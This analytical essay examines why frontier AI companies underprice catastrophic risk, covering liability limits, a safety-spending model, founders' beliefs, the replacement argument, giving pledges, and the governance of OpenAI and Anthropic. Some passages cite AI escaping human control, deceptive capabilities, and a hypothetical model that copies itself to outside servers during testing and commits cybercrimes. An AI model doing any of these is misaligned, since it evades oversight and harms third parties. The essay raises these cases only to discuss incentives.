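# Mission, reputation and employee pressure as reasons for AI companies to take catastrophic risk into account

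## Costs that AI companies do not bear, and what pricing them in would mean

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models. Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, have warned that such models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Most of the loss would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it and are not compensated. A company that seeks only profit has no reason to count such a cost, so it will spend less on preventing a catastrophe than the people exposed to one would want.

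AI companies may still have reasons to consider costs that fall on others. Founders may care what their technology does to strangers, and a charter may bind the company to a purpose besides profit. Customers may leave a careless company, and employees may refuse to work for one. Economists call it internalization when pressures like these lead a company's decision-makers to treat an outside cost as their own. Internalization is usually partial, so it matters how much of the outside harm the company takes into account, and for how long.

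Experts see a mismatch between those who take risks with AI and those who would suffer the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. One of the risks they rated most severe was models with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that this risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years if everyone carried on as before. This estimate is a judgment that cannot be checked against an observed frequency.

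Explanations of why the world might get too little AI safety tend to take one of two forms. The market-failure account is that companies neglect harm they do not pay for. The government-failure account is that officials who could make them pay do not, because they have their own careers and elections to think about. Both accounts assume that everyone involved is self-interested. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) shows how much that assumption can matter. In its model, companies' pollution harms a great many people a little each. Nobody acts if everyone is purely selfish, but if most shareholders care even slightly about others and can hold a binding vote, they choose what a benevolent planner would choose. Frontier companies differ from that model in many ways, but it gives a reason not to dismiss weak concern for others.

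### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

The law's usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why this fails when the harm is very large. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might consider building a nuclear plant where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, because its expected penalty is a small fraction of the expected harm. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely. Limited liability caps the owners' loss in the same way, since shareholders can lose their investment but not their other property.

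Shavell also showed that the problem is milder where the law excuses anyone who took proper care, because taking care then removes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. But a court has to know what proper care would have been, which is hard to determine for a technology this new.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI companies could survive a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could and that many startups plausibly could not. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), which rose to about $1.75 trillion after a day's trading (The Straits Times, *Anthropic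 pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). A $20 billion judgment would now be little more than 1% of that value. OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

A true catastrophe would still cost more than an AI company could pay. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same figure. At that value, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, more than six times Anthropic's value at its listing. Saeri and colleagues' panel counted either a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. A frontier company could in principle cover a $100 billion loss, but not the loss from a million deaths.

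Executives would be among the victims of a global disaster, so they have a strong selfish reason to prevent one. But at the agencies' figure of $10 million per life, the lives of a hundred executives are worth $1 billion, a thousandth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. Rich people would pay far more than $10 million each to stay alive, but even at a hundred times that figure the total is $100 billion, which doesn't count everyone else's deaths.

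Legislators have tried to make AI companies bear more of these costs. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Easier lawsuits make a company more likely to pay for the harm it does, but they don't raise the maximum it can pay. Trout noted in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which takes the nuclear industry as its precedent, that in practice a liable party's solvency limits its liability whatever the statute provides. Shavell listed criminal penalties among the remedies because prison does not depend on assets. Several US senators from both parties have pushed for criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable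 For Rogue Hacks*.

### How much a company would spend

A small model turns all this into amounts of money. Suppose that a company spends *s* on safety and that the chance of a catastrophe falls as spending rises:

p(s) = p₀ · exp(−ks)

p₀ is the chance of a catastrophe if the company spends nothing, and k measures how effectively spending reduces that chance. Each additional billion removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Jones used the same curve, with one addition that matters below, to ask how much society as a whole should spend.

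Now let L be the company's effective loss, meaning the loss from a catastrophe that it acts as if it would bear, whatever the motive. Like the injurer in Shavell's model, the company picks *s* to minimize the cost of care plus the expected loss, s + p(s)·L. It should keep spending until one more dollar of safety saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens where k·p₀·L·exp(−ks) = 1, and solving for *s* gives

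s* = ln(k·p₀·L) / k

At that level of spending, the remaining risk is 1/(kL). If k·p₀·L is below 1, even the first dollar reduces the company's expected loss by less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing.

A purely selfish company has an effective loss of LF, its own loss. Society's loss, LS, is the company's loss plus everyone else's. Most real companies presumably fall somewhere between, and a single number can say where:

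L = LF + α(LS − LF)

The mission weight α is the fraction of other people's losses that a company's decision-makers count as their own. Broccardo and colleagues gave each person in their model a weight of this kind, from 0 for someone wholly selfish to 1 for someone who values others' welfare as much as their own.

In this invented example, p₀ is 5% and k is 0.5 per $1 billion, so each billion spent cuts the remaining risk by about 39%. No evidence supports either value. The company's own loss is $1 trillion, close to what frontier companies are now worth, and society's loss is $100 trillion, equivalent to ten million deaths at the agencies' price.

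| Mission weight α | Effective loss | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish company) | $1 trillion | $6.4 billion | 0.2% | $200 billion |
| 1% | $2 trillion | $7.8 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| 10% | $10.9 trillion | $11.2 billion | 0.018% | $18 billion |
| 100% (social optimum) | $100 trillion | $15.6 billion | 0.002% | $2 billion |

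With a mission weight of 1%, the company spends $1.4 billion more and society's expected loss falls by $100 billion. The effect is this large because society's loss is a hundred times the company's, so 1% of it equals everything the company itself has at stake. Measured by the sum of spending and society's expected loss, a weight of 1% closes just over half the gap between the selfish company and the social optimum, and a weight of 10% closes about 94% of it. Even slight concern for society can therefore make a large difference, provided decision-makers act on it. The mission weight describes how a company sets its budget, so a company whose founders talk about humanity's future but which budgets like the first row of the table has a mission weight of zero.

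### What the model leaves out

The lesson about small weights depends heavily on k, the effectiveness of safety spending, which nobody knows. If spending is fifty times less effective, with k at 0.01 per $1 billion, the selfish company and the company with a mission weight of 1% both spend nothing and leave the full 5% risk in place. A company with a weight of 10% spends about $170 billion, which still leaves a risk of 0.9%, while the social optimum is $391 billion. Slight concern for others does a lot of good when cheap precautions are available but may do none otherwise. Jones found the same sensitivity for the whole economy. He ran ten million simulations, drawing the size of the danger and the effectiveness of spending at random. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

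Jones added a floor to the curve, a part of the risk that no amount of spending removes. In his baseline, the floor is half of the total risk. With the same floor in the example above, a 2.5% risk would remain however much the company spent. Only building later, or not building, would reduce it, and the model leaves out delay because it treats the decision to build as already made.

Yet whether to go ahead at all is the first decision that Shavell's utility got wrong. The selfish company in the example faces a private cost of $8.4 billion, made up of $6.4 billion in safety spending and $2 billion in expected loss to itself. It will go ahead with any project worth more than that to its owners, even though the expected loss to society is $200 billion. Going ahead might still be right, since the public may gain far more from AI than the company can charge for, but the company's own accounts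 would not show whether it is.

Rivals are missing too, and a company that expects a competitor to run the same risk anyway has less reason to hold back.

### Where each motive enters

Mission affects α, and is easily confused with a belief that the technology is dangerous, which affects p₀. In the example, a selfish founder who puts the danger at 10% will spend $7.8 billion, the same as a founder who puts it at 5% and has a mission weight of 1%. A founder's alarm about AI is therefore weak evidence of concern for other people.

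Reputation raises LF, because a company that customers abandon after an accident loses more than its fines and repair bills. But it cannot raise LF above the value of the company. In the example, a catastrophe already wipes out the whole trillion, so reputation adds nothing. Reputation matters more for accidents that a company would survive.

Staff pressure makes carelessness expensive immediately, even without an accident or a change in the leaders' values. Suppose that employees resign or work less willingly, costing the company 50 cents for every dollar by which its safety budget falls short of what they think right. Another dollar of safety spending then costs the company only 50 cents net. The selfish company raises its spending to $7.8 billion and the risk falls by half, the same result as if its leaders had a mission weight of 1%. The effect lasts only as long as employees can carry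 out their threat.

Trout suspects that motives that don't appear on a balance sheet matter a good deal in the AI industry. The standard judgment-proof model counts only the money a firm has now and ignores future profits and everything that is not money. Trout's gut feeling is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk would not act much differently if a law required OpenAI and Musk's company xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. This is plausible, but ambition could explain it just as well as conscience.

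### Safety that pays for itself

Profit is enough of a motive for a great deal of safety work. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's platform, the client can take its business elsewhere, so the seller has good commercial reasons to prevent it. Buyers often cannot see how safe a product is, which weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Trout's example of harm to third parties is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing, before anyone has bought it, and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims were never customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

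So a large safety budget proves little about motives. The selfish company in the example spends $6.4 billion, so an observer who saw a real company spend that much would learn nothing about its mission weight. Even if the company spent $11 billion, the observer could not be sure without knowing p₀, k and LF.

Broccardo and colleagues give an example of when a choice reveals how much someone cares about others. A doctor is deciding whether to be among the first to take a new vaccine. It is worth 20 to the doctor and another 100 to the people the doctor would otherwise infect. If getting vaccinated costs less than 20, even a selfish doctor will do it. If it costs 30, only doctors who give other people's welfare a weight above 0.1 will. Getting vaccinated therefore puts a lower bound on how much a doctor cares about others only when it costs more than 20.

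The equivalent for an AI company is a precaution that loses money even after the company has counted the customers it keeps, the lawsuits it avoids and the staff it retains. Such cases are hard to identify from outside, because a company may accept a loss now to improve its reputation later. A profitable precaution also doesn't show that the company acted for profit, since a doctor who cares deeply about patients will take the cheap vaccine too. But unlike a safety budget alone, revenue that a company gives up, or a release that it delays while a competitor sells, can at least give a lower bound on how much weight the company puts on its mission.

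## Founders who believe their own technology is dangerous

Several founders of frontier companies went into AI believing it might end in disaster. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer the next year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI. Dario Amodei and six colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. He explained at a Council on Foreign Relations event that they thought AI models were unpredictable and hard to control, and that such an important technology had to be built well.

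Amodei has publicly estimated the danger since at least July 2023, when he told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that things would go wrong. By February 2024, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). In September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). These estimates describe different outcomes, so they don't show that he grew more worried. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

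A founder who expects AI to be dangerous has reason to spend more on preventing harm once the company has decided to build it, but the founder's reason for building it at all is less obvious.

### What a selfish founder would risk

Founders would die in an extinction like everyone else, but they also gain more than almost anyone if AI succeeds. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones worked out how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, and that each year of using it brings a chance δ of 1% that everyone dies. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

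δ · v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, measured in years of that consumption. Jones put a year of life at about $250,000 and average American consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. The expected loss from another year is then 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

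How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility), which economists measure with a number γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today. By then they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, however much people consume. People should then stop after four and a half years, having run a total risk of 4%. And if the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the risk in the first year already outweighs the benefit, so they should never start. Jones made up both danger levels for illustration.

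He also considered a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes the world permanently better. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on the benefits if AI goes well.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

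Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. A person who stands to gain a century of life can rationally risk some of the years they already have.

These limits are for someone with average American consumption. Rich people should accept less risk for money, since they have more to lose and another dollar does little for them. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that a founder who consumes a hundred times the average should accept no more than a 0.07% risk, even in return for infinite consumption. If AI would also double the founder's life expectancy, the limit rises to 25%. So a selfish founder could accept risks as high as those Amodei describes in return for a longer life, but not for money alone.

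Amodei's hopes for AI are largely medical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that no one could have treated fifty years ago. He offers this as a reason to want the cures for everybody, though it would be just as good a reason for someone who wanted them only for himself.

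Jones's model assumes that everyone has the same consumption and shares equally in the gains, so a gamble that is right for one person is right for all. This assumption doesn't hold for founders. A founder who expects extra decades of life may accept a 25% risk for everyone, including people who expect only faster growth and would accept at most 5%. Founders may also be unusually willing to take risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that the decision to deploy AI will fall to a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion. Musk said in July 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen, a kind of curiosity that Jones's model doesn't include.

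### Founders who care about other people

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, showed that people who work partly because they believe in a mission will work hard for smaller bonuses when their employer shares it. Investors can therefore get a great deal of effort for less pay from founders who believe in their company's mission. But that effort goes into whatever the mission is, and a frontier company's mission includes building AI as well as making it safe.

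Concern for others therefore doesn't always favor caution. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption. A year's delay would then mean 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. In a population of eight billion, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A founder who counts every life equally should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points or more, and otherwise proceed. A founder who expected less from AI should accept the delay for a smaller reduction. Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for waiting, although Jones found that it can have the opposite effect if those generations would also live longer.

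To matter, a founder's convictions must also affect how the company spends its money. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Bénabou and Tirole (2010) gave three explanations for socially responsible companies. Some companies take a longer view of profit than their investors do. Others do good on behalf of customers, employees or shareholders who want them to. In others, managers pursue their own values with the shareholders' money. When acting on a founder's belief that AI is dangerous reduces profit, the third explanation fits best, and the belief then influences the company only while the founder stays in control. Bénabou and Tirole also stressed that generosity mixes real concern with a wish to look good, both to other people and to oneself.

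### The replacement argument

Founders usually say they can care about other people and still build AI they think is this dangerous, because somebody worse would take their place if they stayed out. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that if one company does not build the technology, "others will do so nearly as fast". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

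Invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose that a careful company would run a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that the rival who would otherwise take its place would run a 10% risk. If replacement is certain, the careful company halves the danger by taking part. But its entry also speeds up the field, because it attracts money and gives competitors something to catch up with. That leaves less time to make the models safe. Taking part still helps unless the speed-up adds 5 percentage points or more. In general it helps when

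own risk + risk added by speeding up the field < chance of replacement × rival's risk

If the chance of replacement is only 50%, the company does no good even if it speeds up nothing.

Any one AI company today can reasonably assume that others would almost certainly take its place if it stopped. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would not stop if Anthropic closed. They might act differently if everyone were asked to slow down together. In January Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was calling for one. OpenAI's leaders had moved in the same direction, a rare agreement among the major labs, though Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. If rivals would agree to slow down, a founder has more options than building at full speed or leaving the field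 to someone worse.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a careful company replaces a careless one. Usually the careless company builds its model anyway. If the careful company's model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the rival's carries 10%, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5%, which is worse than the 10% from the rival alone. A founder might reply that whoever first builds a very powerful model will settle the outcome for everyone. If that is true and the careful company has a 30% chance of being first, the overall risk is 8.5%. Taking part then still helps, but only if the faster development it causes adds less than 1.5 percentage points of risk, compared with 5 points if the careful company replaced the rival.

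The industry's history supports the less flattering version. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. Each of these three companies became another frontier developer without replacing the company its founders distrusted.

Two companies can also make the argument about each other. If each puts its own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, they can't both be right. OpenAI's 2018 Charter offers a remedy by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even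 chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

If every company kept such a promise and they agreed on which of them was safest, the others would stop racing it. But OpenAI kept for itself the decision about whether a rival was safety-conscious, and said it would work out the details case by case. A founder who believes the replacement argument already thinks the rivals are worse. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) has no stop-and-assist clause. It says only that OpenAI expects to need, at times, to collaborate with governments and other developers before proceeding.

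How much a single company speeds up the field is hard to measure. If its rivals are nearly as fast, it doesn't add much speed, but it may not add much safety either, because it is so easy to replace. To do good by taking part, a company must affect how carefully others build more than how fast they build. Anthropic's plans make this difficult. After a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

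The best defense of taking part is that a careful company can make its rivals safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build carefully and still make money, and competitors have to match it on safety. Suppose this lowers the rival's risk from 10% to 8%. With the same 30% chance of being first, the overall risk falls to 7.1%, so the company could add up to 2.9 percentage points by speeding up development without making the risk higher than if it had stayed out. This defense doesn't require the careful company to win or come close. But nobody can observe how careless the rivals would have been otherwise.

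The replacement argument works just as well for a selfish founder. Someone who will face the 10% risk whatever they do has a financial reason to own shares in the company that creates it. So acting on the argument doesn't show that a founder cares about anyone else.

### Reasons to distrust what founders believe

People who think AI is too dangerous to build don't start companies to build it. If the true risk is 10%, would-be founders' guesses are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and only those who guess below 5% go ahead, the founders' average guess will be 2.5%. That is a quarter of the true risk, even though the average guess among all would-be founders is correct.

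Yet the founders who give numbers don't sound like optimists. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Amodei's range starts at 10%, though he sometimes describes a broader set of outcomes. Marks says that more senior employees are more worried. Selection has probably favored optimism about other things, such as how much good AI will do or how much safer one's own company is than its rivals. Optimism about relative safety matters more here, because the replacement argument depends on the gap between the company's own risk and the rival's. Suppose the rival's risk is 10%. If the careful company's true risk is 9% instead of 5%, the risk it can add by speeding up the field before it does net harm falls from 5 points to 1, even if the rival would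 certainly have taken its place.

Amodei has called the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely an "outrageous lie" (Fortune, 2025). The replacement argument requires only that his company be safer than whoever would take its place, but founders can easily overestimate how safe their own company is by comparison.

Founders who believe their technology is dangerous can still have a financial reason to keep building it. In January 2026 Forbes put each Anthropic founder's net worth at about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares. At November's listing price of $83, that stake was worth about $20 billion. A founder who decided that the company should stop would have to accept losing most of that money.

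Amodei's risk estimate hasn't fallen as his fortune has grown. But a founder can hold a high estimate and give up little if he also believes that stopping would be useless. If self-interest has distorted anything, it is more likely his belief that others would take Anthropic's place than his estimate of the danger, because that belief protects his fortune. In September, two months before the listing, he called for a slowdown, which is some evidence against such a distortion. The evidence would be stronger if he had wanted a slowdown that made Anthropic lose ground to its rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone.

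Talk of danger can be good for business. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people took this for either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the company's listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But marketing doesn't explain why Legg and Altman said much the same before they had a product to sell, and it is an unlikely reason for Hubinger to admit that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

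Companies can easily profess a mission and easily rewrite it. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 version was cut to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety (Willison 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). A company can drop safety from its mission statement without becoming less careful, but if the word was that easy to remove, it was never much of a constraint.

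### Giving the money away

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, which comes to $112 billion in total at the listing price, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Their interest in giving seems to be older than the company. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan first bonded over philanthropy as doctoral students, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

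A founder who keeps the promise will have about $4 billion left out of $20 billion. When the shares gain a dollar, the founder is only 20 cents richer, so a selfish founder has a fifth as much to gain from rushing out a new model. This probably changes the founder's incentives less than it seems to, because $4 billion already buys nearly anything a person could want. In Jones's model with γ at 2, someone whose consumption falls from a thousand times the average to two hundred times loses less than a thousandth of the satisfaction they get from being alive. By that measure, the founder gives up money that should hardly have influenced a selfish person. But most billionaires keep such money, so it must be worth something to them, if only as status or power.

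A founder who cares about others still has a reason to want growth, because a higher share price means the remaining 80 cents provide more money for good causes. Anthropic has built the same incentive into its Public Benefit Fund, a separate pool holding 5% of the company's shares. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

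This reward is large, but small compared with the harm of human extinction. Suppose charity can save a life for $5,000, which is about what the best programs achieve today and surely too low a figure for sums this large. The pledged $112 billion would then save 22 million lives. If slowing down halved the share price, the donations would save 11 million fewer lives, but slowing down would still be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.14 percentage points. A founder who did this calculation would not give up an important precaution for the sake of donations, but the donations could change the decision on a precaution with a small or doubtful benefit.

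All of this assumes that the founders keep their word. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. A founder who had already given the shares away would have much less at stake in a hard decision about safety than one who plans to do so later and still holds the whole $20 billion.

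Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality, not to catastrophe, and nothing in it directs the money toward safety. In the same essay he wrote that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only their wealth. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders together control a narrow majority of the shareholder vote, and that each can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how that majority votes.

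## Trusts, nonprofits and charters that bind a company to its mission

A founder's concern for other people guides the company only while the founder stays in charge and keeps caring. Founders retire, die or lose control to investors, and their successors may care mainly about the share price. J. C. Jacobsen, who founded the Danish brewery Carlsberg, fell out with his son and left the company to a foundation he had created in 1876 to support science. The foundation still controls Carlsberg.

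Suppose an AI company's founders have a mission weight of 10%, and each year there is a 10% chance that control passes permanently to people with a weight of zero. The chance that the founders' concern for others still guides the company after ten years is then 35%. A legal device that cuts the yearly chance of losing control to 3% raises this to 74%. In the earlier invented example, society's expected loss was $18 billion with a weight of 10% and $200 billion with a selfish company. Founders who care about the public therefore have good reason to care who succeeds them.

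Founders may also distrust their future selves, since stopping a release is harder for someone with $20 billion in shares. But rules that bind a founder's successors also stop them from correcting the founder's mistakes. Somebody still has to decide what the mission requires in situations the founder never imagined, and that person may be wrong, timid or as self-interested as any investor.

### What public benefit status requires

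Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

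Delaware's statute doesn't set how much each interest should count. Directors comply if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and avoid decisions that no sensible person would approve. A board that gives the mission 1% of the weight in its decisions and a board that gives it 50% could both pass this test.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, however much a catastrophe would hurt other people. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough, so a campaign group with a rich donor could qualify. It would still have to show that the directors failed a very lenient test. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years. Since 2020, directors have been able to drop the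 company's public benefit status with the approval of a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter requires more.

Public benefit status helps directors who want to give up profit more than it helps outsiders who want to force them to. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

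In the model's terms, the law raises the highest mission weight that directors can safely act on but sets no minimum. The higher limit matters less in everyday decisions, because courts rarely second-guess ordinary business judgments. Any board could defend delaying a dangerous AI model as good for long-run profit. The publicly traded public benefit corporations that Ortutay names sell glasses, insurance and business software, so they offer little guidance on what happens when pursuing the public purpose would cost billions.

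### OpenAI's nonprofit board

A nonprofit has no owners to pay, and state attorneys general can hold it to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. When donations could not cover the cost of training models, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and sold stakes in it to investors, while the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors could not remove the board's members, who chose their own successors.

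On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman, but a board can use its power to dismiss a chief executive only if enough employees stay. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while the same people built similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

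The reason for the dismissal is still disputed. An outside review for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think safety was at least part of it. Both could be right, because a board cannot supervise safety if it cannot believe its chief executive. But the directors never pointed to a specific danger, so the crisis is weak evidence of what staff would do if a board blocked a particular model and explained why.

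In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors must disregard investors' interests on questions of safety and security.

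Altman, or someone he designates, still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then overrule that decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a financial interest, since its stake would be worth $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI has been seeking. If halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would have $32.5 billion less for charity.

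Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the veto remains. He worries more that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 terms if its structure gets in the way of a stock market listing.

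Musk, who had helped to found and fund the nonprofit, sued OpenAI to enforce its original purpose, but a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, elected officials with many other duties, are therefore still the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its purpose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders were free to design a structure from scratch, and their lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain the result in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court for neglecting them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows to serve an aim instead of particular people. Humanity cannot sue to enforce that aim, so the terms the lawyers described give the power to Anthropic itself and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of the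 company for long enough, but not to campaigners or governments.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request information from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets. The trustees make no money from Anthropic's success, so they lack the OpenAI Foundation's financial reason to favor growth.

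Four of the Trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without a technical background could still choose directors who have one, but would find it harder to tell whether those directors had missed something.

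The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it choose directors but carries no right to profits. Ortutay gives the most precise account of how Anthropic fills its seven board seats after the listing.

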